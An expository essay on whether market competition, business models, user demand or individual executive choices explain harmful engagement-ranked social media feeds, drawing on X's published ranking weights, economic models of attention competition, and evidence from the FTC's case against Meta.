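# Whether market competition or individual choices explain harmful recommender system design

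## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what would count as explaining their harms

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts or videos each user sees. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X all depend on recommender systems that rely heavily on engagement, meaning measured user activity such as time spent, clicks, likes, comments, shares and return visits. Critics blame this ranking for compulsive use, the spread of divisive and hateful content, and harm to teenagers, but they disagree about why companies build feeds this way. The competition explanation is that rivalry for users' attention would produce harmful designs whoever ran the companies, because a company that held back would lose its users to one that did not. The individual-choice explanation is that particular executives or staff could have chosen safer designs and did not.

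The right policy depends partly on which explanation is correct. If competition is the cause, punishing one company's executives will leave feeds much as they were, and a rule that binds only one company may just send its users elsewhere. If executives had room to choose, personal blame and lawsuits against single firms make more sense. Meta's 2026 settlement with US states can be read as evidence for either view. Meta accepted new protections for teenagers, but the stricter ones take effect only once Snap, TikTok and YouTube are bound by equivalent ones, which is what a company would ask for if it feared losing teenagers to its rivals. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, instead took the settlement as a sign that Meta had room to choose. Meta had said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break its products, but it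 agreed to change them when it faced almost all of the state attorneys general.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X is the easiest platform to describe, because on 13 August 2026 it published the working settings of its main feed, For You, a release that Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, reported the same day. Opening the app sets off a search for candidates. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the published code, puts their number at a few thousand. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest are unconnected content, meaning posts recommended from accounts that the user does not follow. A machine-learning model then makes about sixty predictions for each post, most of them probabilities that this user will do a particular thing: like it, reply, repost it, copy its link, mute its author, report it. The system multiplies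 every prediction by a fixed weight and adds the products:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action on the list, say a like, and w₁ is the weight X gives to likes. Posts with higher scores go higher in the feed. X then adjusts the scores. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and lowers the scores of an author's second and third posts so that no author fills the screen. X keeps fifty posts after scoring and shows the user thirty-five.

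Ordering content by a weighted sum of this kind is called engagement-based ranking, and X is not the only platform that does it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with specialists from seven major platforms, describes a weighted sum of engagement predictions as the typical core of a ranking system, often with hundreds of additional terms. The kinds of engagement differ between companies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that Facebook combines likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube predicts how long the user will watch. According to Narayanan, companies use engagement for a practical reason. A company may care about advertising revenue or keeping people happy, but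 neither goal determines which of two posts to show a given person at a given moment, and neither can be measured post by post. Companies use engagement as a proxy because it gives them feedback on every post.

In X's August settings, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, according to the Russian trade-press report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). Pressing "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, and reporting a post −234. Each weight multiplies a probability, and X's developers explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to register in the total. People online misread the weights when they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

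Suppose a user follows two people. One is a friend who follows back and has posted a holiday photograph. The other is a political commentator who does not follow back and has posted an insult aimed at the opposing party. With invented probabilities, and X's August weights for three of the actions, the sums come out like this:

| Predicted action | Weight | Friend's photograph | Commentator's insult |
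|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0 | 0.001 |
| **Score** | | **0.20** | **0.29** |

The insult ranks first because there is a six per cent chance that the user will reply to it. JOPR found a rule in X's code that adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by people who follow each other. Applying that rule raises the reply weight for the friend's photograph to 20 and its score to 0.50, which puts it first. Cutting the reply weight to 1 for everybody would also have put the photograph first, with a score of 0.12 against 0.05 for the insult. The user, the posts and the predictions stay the same throughout, and the order changes only because of a number in a settings file that somebody at X chose.

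The reply weight is particularly sensitive. In a study of X covered in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, most likes and reposts went to content that users agreed with. Replies made up just 6.8% of interactions, but the researchers saw people use them to engage with posts at odds with their own values.

### Tests and targets

Companies often change the weights in their engagement formulas. In March 2023 Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish its formula. Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the company stored the weights apart from the main code because it needed to adjust them so frequently. A reply then counted for as much as 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis from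 CSMaP, New York University's social media research centre. By August 2026 a reply counted for five. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew from −43.2 that August to −55.72 in December. Twitter's own documentation, reproduced in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, says the company first set the weights so that each kind of action contributed about equally, then "periodically adjusted the weights to optimize for platform metrics".

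Companies usually do this with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign some users to a changed feed, leave others on the old one, and compare what the two groups do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a company can set a target, and "Facebook maximises engagement" could be a claim about any of them. The first is the company's overall goals, such as daily active users and revenue. The second is the goals of individual teams, which staff measure over six to twelve months against a group of users who never received the team's changes. The third is the measures used to decide whether a single change goes live, typically after a test of one or two weeks. The fourth is the weights in the ranking formula.

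A harmful design can come out of testing without anyone having proposed it. Suppose an engineer tries forty small changes and the team keeps the six that raise clicks over two weeks. If angry posts attract more clicks, the surviving changes will tend to favour angry posts. But people chose the measure and the length of the test. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, which made clickbait thumbnails ubiquitous, and then switched to watch time. When it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down after three weeks but up after three months, so a launch test of ordinary length would have counted against the change. An owner can also shape the measures. CSMaP noted that Twitter's 2023 code fed figures on Elon Musk's own experience of the site into the system staff used to decide which changes to ship.

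What counts as engagement can also change. X's 2023 formula apparently did not predict how long a user would pause on a post. Narayanan welcomed this because people stare at trashy things they would never repost. But X's August 2026 settings gave a small positive weight to each second of viewing. In October, Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users would finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

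### The harms in dispute

The amount of harm is contested, and the evidence is much better for some harms than for others. It is strongest for exposure to divisive content. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter in which users shared posts about their political opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 observation that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* examined Twitter's ranking directly and found that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected for them.

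The effect of such exposure on people's opinions is harder to establish. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom change polarisation or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. This is weak evidence of safety, since small effects on attitudes could add up over years. The obvious alternative, a chronological feed, is also an imperfect baseline. When researchers gave users such a feed in 2020, the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ranked feeds used quality scores as well as engagement predictions, and the chronological feeds presumably lost some of that filtering.

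The most useful study of compulsive use is *Digital Addiction* (2022), in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid American smartphone users to cut back and offered them tools for limiting their screen time. Participants still used social media less after the payments stopped, and the limits reduced their use substantially. The economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This is good evidence that many people use these apps more than they would like, but it does not separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications, endless scrolling or having friends on the apps.

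The argument about minors is the least settled. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that existing research did not show social media changing adolescent health at the population level, but accepted that it can harm individual young people. An average effect near zero is compatible with serious harm to a minority. Some experiences, such as sexual approaches from adult strangers, harm minors regardless of what surveys of average mood find.

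### Four candidate causes and how to test them

We can test the individual-choice explanation by asking whether the harmful design would remain if different people had made the decisions (the replacement test). Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022 came fairly close to such a test, because he replaced the company's leadership. Narayanan found that the ranking system published the following spring was of the standard kind most major platforms use, so the general method survived the change of owner. The same code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four, which looks much more like one owner's policy. But the takeover was a poor experiment, since many advertisers left at about the same time and the company's sources of income changed along with its management.

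Competition explains the harm if a company without rivals would run a calmer feed. Competing companies often arrive at the same results. One of the paper's contributors, who had worked at Facebook, said in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that other companies had found many of the same things, and called them "basic physics of social media". But this convergence alone doesn't show that competition is the cause, because these companies also tend to sell advertising and serve the same people.

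The business-model explanation is that selling attention to advertisers produces harmful designs even in a monopoly, because every extra minute of use is another minute to sell. The test is to change the revenue source, for instance to subscriptions, and see whether the feed changes. Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive feed designers' decisions and that the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable. Advertising sometimes discourages harmful designs too. Companies care about the quality of posts partly to satisfy advertisers, and X rearranges posts after ranking so that advertisements appear only beside compatible content.

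User demand is another possible explanation. Feeds may be full of quarrels because people like quarrels, in which case any system that served users well would show them the same content. One way to test this is to rank content by what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* explored such a ranking and found that it showed less angry, partisan and hostile content, but might reinforce echo chambers. So demand, at least as users describe it, does not account for all of the anger. Survey answers are not necessarily a better guide to preferences than clicks, though, since people may describe their tastes as higher than they are. A defender of the demand explanation can also point out that users often make little use of the controls platforms already give them.

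These causes can act together, which makes the tests harder to interpret. The cost of restraint is the engagement or revenue a platform loses by adopting a less harmful design. Suppose this cost is 2% of revenue, and the people who might plausibly run the company would accept losses of between nothing and 5%. The choice of manager then matters a great deal, because some would adopt the design and others would not. If a new competitor pushes the cost up to 8%, none of them will accept it, so competition has removed the choice and replacing the manager changes nothing. Ranking experiments and formal models are needed to study how large the cost is and how far rivalry raises it.

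A test can also miss a real cause. If rivalry and advertising are each sufficient to produce the harmful design, it will survive either removing the rivals or changing the revenue source. Someone who ran the two tests separately would wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered. If the harm requires both factors, either change eliminates it, and two camps could each wrongly claim to have found the whole explanation.

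### Structural explanation

Philosophers have studied what it means for circumstances, rather than the people in them, to explain an outcome. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in *Program Explanation* (1990), use the example of a sealed glass flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. One molecule did the damage in the sense that it struck the part of the glass that gave way, but the water was so hot that another would have broken the glass if that one had missed. Jackson and Pettit say the temperature "programs for" the cracking, meaning that it all but guarantees that some molecule will break the glass, even though only molecules strike it.

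Sally Haslanger's *What Is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2016) discusses an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher announces that exactly one student will get an A, and Mary gets it for an original essay. Her essay explains why she got the A, but not why there was only one, which follows from the teacher's rule whatever the students wrote. For Haslanger, a structural explanation shows how people's positions in a network of social relations limit what they can do.

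On this approach, a structure explains an outcome when the outcome would survive many changes in the individuals involved. If the competition explanation is right, replacing the executive who approves a harmful ranking change would make little difference. But this depends heavily on how the outcome is described. Large platforms' general practice of ranking posts by predicted engagement outlasted a complete change of leadership at Twitter, while X's specific penalty of 43.2 for "not interested" changed before the end of the autumn. The decisions that people argue about in court, such as what to recommend to a thirteen-year-old, are more specific than the general practice but less specific than a single penalty value, and a good structural explanation of the general practice does not automatically cover them.

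Competition, dependence on advertising and users' habits are all possible structural explanations for a design that survives every change of management. It is also unclear whom to imagine as the replacement when testing whether a design depends on who runs the company. An adult picked at random might run Instagram quite differently from anyone its owners would accept. If owners appoint only people who put growth first, the design will stay the same under each of them, as much because of the appointments as because of the market.

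Whether anyone intended or expected a harm is a separate question. A harm is intended when someone aims at it or uses it as a means, foreseen when they expect it but go ahead for other reasons, and unintended when they don't expect it. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the ranking system had been missing data on which users follow each other, and that this had left reply sections feeling "more like a battleground", according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). On that account the hostility was unintended. If X had noticed the gap and left it alone because replies had increased, the hostility would have been foreseen.

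Compulsive use fits these categories less neatly. A team with a target for time spent is aiming at longer use, and for some users longer use is the harm, even if nobody on the team wishes them ill. A harm's category also doesn't determine which of the four causes explains it. An executive may know about a harm, dislike it, and approve the design anyway because they believe a rival would otherwise take the users. If that belief is true, the harm has a structural explanation even though the executive foresaw it. Whether the pressure excuses the decision is a separate moral question.

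## Economic models of competition for attention

An executive who says that a rival would otherwise take the users is making a claim about incentives. An example with invented numbers shows what this claim requires. Two platforms serve the same people, and each can choose restrained ranking or engaging ranking, which shows more of the posts that provoke compulsive or angry use. The table gives the daily hours a typical user spends on each platform, with platform A listed first.

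| | B restrained | B engaging |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrained** | 4 and 4 | 2 and 7 |
| **A engaging** | 7 and 2 | 5 and 5 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, care only about how many hours users spend on their platforms. If B is restrained, A gets 7 hours from engaging ranking and 4 from restraint. If B is engaging, A gets 5 or 2. Engaging ranking is better for A whatever B does, which economists call a dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore choose engaging feeds and get 5 hours each. Rivalry isn't the cause, even though neither company would gain by switching to restraint alone. Both do better than they would if both were restrained and got 4 hours each, and a single owner of the two platforms would make the same choice, because 10 hours in total is more than 8. Users may still be badly harmed, since the table doesn't measure how those hours affect them.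 In that case, the business model would explain the harm better than competition would.

Suppose that engaging ranking also reduces a company's payoff by the equivalent of 1.5 hours per user, through lost trust and legal risk. Engaging ranking is still the dominant choice: A gets 5.5 instead of 4 if B is restrained, and 3.5 instead of 2 if B is engaging. But both companies now end up with 3.5, less than the 4 they would each get if both were restrained. In this case competition does trap the companies, because a single owner of both would choose restraint, for a total of 8 rather than 7.

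Business stealing accounts for the difference. When A switches to engaging ranking, it gains 3 hours, of which 2 come from B and only 1 is new. A company deciding for itself compares the cost of engaging ranking with all 3 hours, while a joint owner compares it with the 1 new hour. The trap therefore exists only if the cost is between 1 and 3 hours. At a lower cost, a company would choose engaging ranking with or without a rival, and at a higher cost, no company that counted the cost would choose it. The competition explanation therefore requires a cost in that range as well as evidence that companies are afraid of each other. The range is wider when more of the extra time comes from rivals.

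### Joining an app and spending time on it

The example gives users no way to refuse a bad app. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, built a model in which they can. It has one user and any number of platforms. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service, the user sees these choices and decides which platforms to join, and then the user divides their time among them. The user's payoff is

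u(a₁, d₁) + u(a₂, d₂) + … − C(a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here a₁ is the attention the user gives to platform 1, d₁ is that platform's addictiveness, and C is the cost of the total time, such as forgone wages. The user has at most A units of attention to give. Each platform's revenue comes from advertising and grows with the attention it receives.

In this model, a service is more addictive if it gives the user less benefit overall but makes each further minute worth more once they have joined. Ichihashi and Kim illustrate this with the function u = 1 − e^−(a−d), where a is attention and d is addictiveness. A user who spends one unit of attention on a service with no addictiveness gets a benefit of 0.63, and further time is worth 0.37 per unit at that point. If addictiveness is 0.5, the benefit falls to 0.39 and the value of further time rises to 0.61.

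Ichihashi and Kim justify this by appealing to habit formation. A far-sighted self decides whether to install the app, and short-sighted later selves decide how long to use it. The more a person has used the app, the more they need to use it to get the same satisfaction. This justification applies to people who know that an app would hook them and may avoid it for that reason. Ichihashi and Kim point out that it doesn't apply to people who can join and then use the app cautiously.

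Adding a second platform gives both platforms a reason to be less addictive, because users who have an alternative lose less by leaving a bad platform. It also gives them a reason to be more addictive, because each can now take time from its rival. Which effect is larger depends on how scarce attention is. If users would spend all their available time on a single platform even if it weren't addictive, a monopolist gains nothing by making it addictive, but two competing platforms can each gain a larger share of that time by being slightly more addictive than the other. If attention is plentiful, a monopolist can gain hours by making its platform more addictive until users are about to leave. A rival lowers that limit because users leave sooner when they have an alternative.

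With the function above, and a cost of 0.5 for each unit of attention, the results are:

| Attention available | Addictiveness, one platform | User's payoff, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's payoff, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The second platform makes the user worse off in the first row, despite the added choice, and better off in the second. Adding platforms has much the same effect as reducing the user's available attention. Ichihashi and Kim prove that, for any fixed amount of attention, competition among more than a certain number of platforms is worse for the user than joint management of the same apps would be. The proof requires one extra assumption about how much users value their first moments on an app.

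A monopolist that already has all of the user's time is indifferent between adding no addictiveness and adding some, and the top row depends on the generous assumption that it picks what is best for the user. If it picked the worst option instead, competition would always help. Ichihashi and Kim remove this weakness by making addictiveness costly to produce, which gives a monopolist a reason to avoid it when it brings in no extra time.

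The version with costly addictiveness also produces the trap from the opening example. When addictiveness is expensive enough, competing platforms make their products more addictive than a single owner of all the platforms would, however much attention users have. All of them would earn more if the same limit on addictiveness applied to everyone. Such a company would sincerely want a rule that also applied to its rivals, but would resist one that applied only to itself.

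### Time limits and subscriptions

The model also has implications for the common proposal to limit how long people can use the apps. If there is only one platform, a limit equal to the time people would choose to spend on a non-addictive version eliminates addictiveness, because the company gains nothing by making the app more addictive. If there are two or more platforms, a limit on total time can lower addictiveness but cannot eliminate it, because the companies still compete for shares of the permitted hours. A suitable limit on each app separately does eliminate it.

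A person can't get a better feed by limiting their own screen time, because one user is too small a part of the audience to affect a company's design. This is true even if everyone would gain from all users setting limits. In this model, screen-time tools like those Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested help the people who use them but don't change what the platform offers.

The other proposal is to charge for access. Ichihashi and Kim find that a platform chooses zero addictiveness, even as a monopolist, if it earns a fixed price that doesn't depend on time spent. This result is their paper's clearest support for the business-model explanation, but it probably overstates the effect of subscriptions, since the heaviest users of a real subscription service may be the most likely to renew.

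A healthier feed also doesn't guarantee that the user is better off overall, because a monopolist can set a price that takes the entire benefit. With competing platforms and a fixed total of attention, Ichihashi and Kim prove that users do better with free, somewhat addictive services than with paid, harmless ones. With the same function, two platforms, one unit of attention and no cost of time, the user's payoff is about 0.56 in the free market and 0.48 in the paid one. Users do better in the free market because someone who drops one addictive app gets a lot out of the time they move to the other, so each platform has to leave them a larger benefit to keep them.

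A paid service would also have to win users from free ones. Bhargava (2023), in *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, modelled competition between a free platform funded by attention and a paid one that avoids addictive design. Some users in the model enjoy addictive features, while the paid platform can attract those who dislike them. It can compete under ordinary conditions but struggles when users mainly want to be on the platform everyone else uses. Bhargava suggests taxing engagement on the free platform and using the money to subsidise subscriptions to the paid one.

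### The argument that competition is too weak

Many competition specialists hold nearly the opposite view, that platforms can keep addictive designs because users have so few alternatives. Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein (2022) argue this in detail in *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement*. They expect that if the market had more companies, some would try to stand out by being safer. Sophisticated users would ask for safer products. Less sophisticated users might not see the need, but a safer company would have a reason to explain it to them, perhaps by publishing quality measures or advertising to parents. Users could also consult independent ratings, as they do when buying washing machines.

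Rosenquist and colleagues also object to how courts measure success in these markets. Antitrust lawyers often treat rising output as a sign that consumers are doing well, because people normally buy more of something when it gets better or cheaper. More time spent on an addictive app may instead be a sign that users are doing worse. The objection holds whichever side is right about competition, and it also applies to anyone who cites growing use as proof that competition between platforms serves users.

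They concede that users can't observe the true quality of a feed, so companies compete on how good it seems. They also concede that a safer platform would probably sell fewer advertisements, because its users would be less engaged, and that a subscription service would seem to be charging for something that others give away. As long as addictive design is legal and profitable, they add, managers are likely to feel pressure from boards and shareholders to adopt it. That pressure comes from a company's owners and would exist even if the company had no rivals. Given these large concessions, a new entrant might well copy the incumbent's feed.

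TikTok entered a market that critics considered closed, which makes it the obvious test case. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue that dominant platforms neglect users' experience because network effects and accumulated data protect the platforms from newcomers. They acknowledge that TikTok's success prompted YouTube and Instagram to build similar feeds, but argue that all these feeds still maximise predicted engagement, which benefits advertisers much more than users. They expect this to continue as long as the market is hard to enter and designed to grab attention.

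The reply is only partly convincing. It explains why one entrant wasn't enough to produce a calmer feed, but when a serious competitor did arrive, the established companies imitated its way of holding attention. Cooper and Arnao also note that the established companies' advertising-funded competitors all face the same incentives. If so, their argument depends largely on the source of revenue, and adding more companies funded the same way might change little.

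### Users who ignore the harm

Rosenquist and colleagues assume that enough users notice which platform is safer. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, economists at Bocconi University and the University of Bonn, have modelled what happens when many do not. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2025) sets out the basic argument, and *Addictive Platform Design* (2026) revises it and adds a direct comparison with monopoly.

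The model has two platforms, an incumbent and an entrant. Each chooses what share of its feed to fill with harmful content, which keeps users on the platform longer but leaves them worse off. If both choose the same share, all users prefer the incumbent because it has more data or more users. Rational users take the harm into account when they choose a platform, while behavioural users ignore it. In the basic version, each user joins at most one platform.

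An incumbent with no rival has two sensible options. It can fill the feed with harmful content, lose the rational users and earn as much as possible from the others, or it can limit harmful content just enough to keep everyone. An entrant makes the second option less profitable because rational users can now leave for a rival, so to keep them the incumbent has to match what they would get from an entrant showing no harmful content. The figures below follow from the values that Banchio and colleagues chose for one of their illustrations, in which 10% of users are rational.

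| Incumbent's choice | Harmful share of feed | Users kept | Engagement earned per potential user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the rational users | 100% | 90% | 7.2 |
| Keep everyone, no rival | 70% | 100% | 7.4 |
| Keep everyone, rival present | 46% | 100% | 6.9 |

Without a rival, the incumbent keeps everyone, because that earns it 7.4 and giving up the rational users would earn it 7.2. With a rival, making sure of keeping everyone would earn it only 6.9, so it mostly gives up on the rational users and fills its feed with harmful content. Competition therefore makes the behavioural users much worse off. The rational users don't gain much either, because the incumbent's feed is now so bad that the entrant can add harmful content of its own without losing them.

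The effect of competition depends on the share of users who are rational. With these values, if that share is below about 8%, the incumbent shows only harmful content whether or not it has a rival. If it is above about 14%, rational users are too valuable to lose, so competition forces the incumbent to treat everyone better. Competition is harmful between these two thresholds, and Banchio and colleagues prove that this holds at least just above the lower one.

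They also prove that, all else being equal, users are better off when all of them stay with the incumbent than when some have moved to the entrant. This is not a defence of monopoly, because when everyone stays, the incumbent limits harmful content to keep users from leaving for the entrant. In another of the 2026 illustrations, again with 10% of users rational, steadily improving the entrant at first reduces the harmful content that users see. Once the entrant is good enough, the incumbent stops trying to keep the rational users, and the expected amount of harmful content on both platforms jumps.

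Raising awareness has mixed effects too. As more users become rational, platforms show less harmful content, but the incumbent may take the whole market because keeping every user becomes worthwhile. Rules that make it easier to switch platforms, such as data portability, don't help users when awareness is very low, since the entrant uses its improved position to show its rational users more harmful content. Banchio and colleagues therefore recommend designing competition policy and consumer protection together. The ideal outcome, with no harmful content on either platform, is possible in their model if the platforms are equally attractive and enough users are rational. Even a small advantage for the incumbent rules it out, because the incumbent can then add a little harmful content without losing any users.

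The results don't depend on users being mistaken. In an extension to the 2025 paper by Banchio and colleagues, all users understand the harm but some can't leave the incumbent. If there are enough of these captive users, the incumbent exploits them and lets the others go, just as it does with behavioural users. Lock-in, which Cooper and Arnao blame for the lack of competition, is therefore also a reason adding a competitor may not help.

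### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree more about what kind of choice a user makes than about economics. The comparison with washing machines assumes that a customer picks one product and rejects the others. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competing platforms would choose zero addictiveness if users could join only one, which is the result Rosenquist and colleagues hope for. The harm in the model arises because people keep several apps on the same phone. Each platform then only has to be good enough to stay installed, and after that it competes for users' time.

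Limiting users to one platform protects them if they can see what they are choosing, but either condition alone may fail. The basic model of Banchio and colleagues limits people to one platform, and the harm persists because many of them ignore it. When people can join both platforms, no user benefits from being on them in any equilibrium where some people join both. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the user understands every platform perfectly, and competition can still make the feeds worse.

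The two sides also disagree about whether users have more time to give. Rosenquist and colleagues focus on concentrated markets where users have no alternatives. These markets resemble the lower row of the first results table, where the monopolist does the most damage. Someone who thinks teenagers already give these apps all the time they have would place the market in the upper row. Both views could be right about different groups of users, or about the same market ten years apart.

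Finally, all of these results assume that the features that hold attention make the service worse. Ichihashi and Kim also solved a version in which a feature makes an app both more valuable and harder to stop using, as better song recommendations might. In that version, competition improves quality however much attention is available. Anyone claiming that competition harms users therefore has to show that users would be better off without the particular feature. High use can't establish this, because use rises in both versions.

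### Traps that need no second platform

In some models, harmful feeds arise without any rivalry between companies. In *Bad Networks* (*Journal of Public Economics*), Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton of the University of New South Wales describe social media as a rat race in which users compete for likes and followers. This competition brings no collective benefit because one person's status comes at another's expense. Donaldson's 2026 summary for the university, *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, explains that a few "instigators" join early for the visibility, and "resistors", who dislike the platform, follow when the social disadvantage of staying away becomes too great.

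Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a student loses 1 by being on an app that all their friends use, would lose 3 by being the only one off it, and would lose nothing if the app didn't exist. Every student stays, though all would prefer that the app didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found evidence of this pattern in experiments with college students. In the invented example, a charge of less than 2 per user wouldn't make anyone leave. For this reason, Akerlof, Holden and Thornton conclude that a tax set to match the harm each extra user does to others may leave an established network intact, and that only a much higher tax or a ban might break up the network.

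The platform has a reason to make the rat race worse, even if it is the only platform in the market, because fiercer competition for status draws in more people. In the model, the harm therefore has a structural cause, but that cause is competition among users rather than among platforms. Breaking up the company or merging it with its rivals wouldn't by itself stop users from competing.

A well-meaning monopolist could also build a feed that serves its users badly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. Each user has impulsive and forward-looking preferences that conflict. A long session may mean that the content was valuable or only that it was hard to stop, and the platform's data look much the same in both cases. Cooper and Arnao compare such a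 platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, not knowing that the guest was trying to eat better.

In this model, whether more engagement makes users happier depends on how the platform obtains it. Better content can raise both engagement and happiness, but more tempting content can raise engagement while making users less happy. A series of such changes may look successful until users suddenly give up the platform. Better motives among executives wouldn't prevent this, though better measurement might. The model therefore weakens a simple version of the individual-choice explanation, in which harmful feeds show that executives are indifferent to users' wellbeing. It does much less to excuse executives who know from their own research that users regret the time they spend.

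### What the models take for granted

Every model of competition described here assumes that companies pursue attention or profit, and none includes an executive who might settle for less. In the costly version of the opening example, a company that held back alone would keep the value of 2 hours per user instead of 3.5, and the model assumes that this loss rules out holding back. The models show the direction in which competition pushes companies, but not how much of that pressure a particular person could have resisted.

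These models also can't establish whether real markets meet their assumptions. Ichihashi and Kim's result depends on how much of an app's extra time comes from rivals, which researchers have to learn by measuring substitution between apps. The results of Banchio and colleagues depend on the share of rational users. Their 2025 paper cites evidence that up to 60% of social media users have self-control problems. If the other 40% were rational in the model's sense, they would far exceed the 14% above which competition helped in the illustration. But that threshold comes from values chosen to illustrate the model, not estimated from any platform, and people can have self-control problems while knowing that an app is bad for them.

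Banchio and colleagues speculate that Instagram and TikTok, with their young users and intense rivalry, may be in the range where weakening the incumbent's advantage doesn't help. They interpret the competition between X and newer rivals such as Threads and Bluesky as sorting, in which people who mind harmful content leave X and it caters more to those who remain. They call these cases only illustrative and say they are designing separate work to measure harmful content, awareness and the strength of competition on actual platforms.

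The fact that every large platform has chosen an engaging feed doesn't show whether the platforms would earn more under mutual restraint. In the opening example, both companies choose engaging ranking whether it loses them 0.9 or 1.1 hours per user. At 0.9, they earn slightly more than they would under mutual restraint and would oppose a rule imposing it on both of them. At 1.1, they earn slightly less and would welcome the rule.

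## Market evidence that rivals change each other's feeds

The competition explanation holds only if users move between apps readily enough for a company to lose their time to rivals, and if companies redesign their feeds in response. The most detailed evidence on both comes from an antitrust case in which Meta had a strong incentive to show that it faced strong competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, sued Meta in December 2020, arguing that it had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time.

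Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's monopolisation case on 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*, describes this as the government's first defeat on the merits in its monopolisation cases against big technology platforms. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Boasberg found that Meta had about 30% of the time Americans spent on the apps in the market when TikTok and YouTube were included. Without YouTube, its share was 54% by the FTC's expert's figures, which Boasberg also thought too low for a monopoly.

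### Paying people to use Facebook and Instagram less

Boasberg considered a 2023 experiment the best single piece of evidence on what people use instead of Meta's apps. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, ran the experiment. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. List and his coauthors all worked for Meta in the case, though Meta did not fund the paper.

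The researchers recruited about 6,300 American adults with Android phones and installed software that recorded the time they spent on every app. They assigned each person to a Facebook or an Instagram experiment. For four weeks, a randomly chosen half of each group earned $4 for every hour they cut from their use of the app, while the other half received a fixed weekly payment. People paid to avoid Facebook used it for about 50 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which averaged about 80 minutes. On Instagram, the difference was 34 minutes a day, and the comparison group averaged 51.

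The software also recorded how people spent the time they saved. Economists call the share that goes to a particular alternative its diversion ratio. The ratios below come from Goodman and colleagues' results.

| Where the time went | Time cut from Facebook | Time cut from Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| YouTube | 8.4% | 18.9% |
| TikTok | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| Snapchat | 0.7% | 2.2% |
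| Meta's other main app | 5.0% | 13.4% |
| Games | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| Web browsers | 9.5% | 18.3% |
| Everything else | 17.9% | 4.6% |

YouTube gained more time than any other single app in both experiments, which could simply be because people already used it a lot. To adjust for this, List divided each app's share of the saved time by its share of people's time before the experiment. A result above 1 means that people turned to the app more than their earlier use would predict. TikTok scored 2.7 in both experiments, YouTube 2.1 and 2.5, and Snapchat 1.9 and 2.1. Apart from Meta's own apps, the only other score much above 1 was 1.6, for web browsers in the Instagram experiment.

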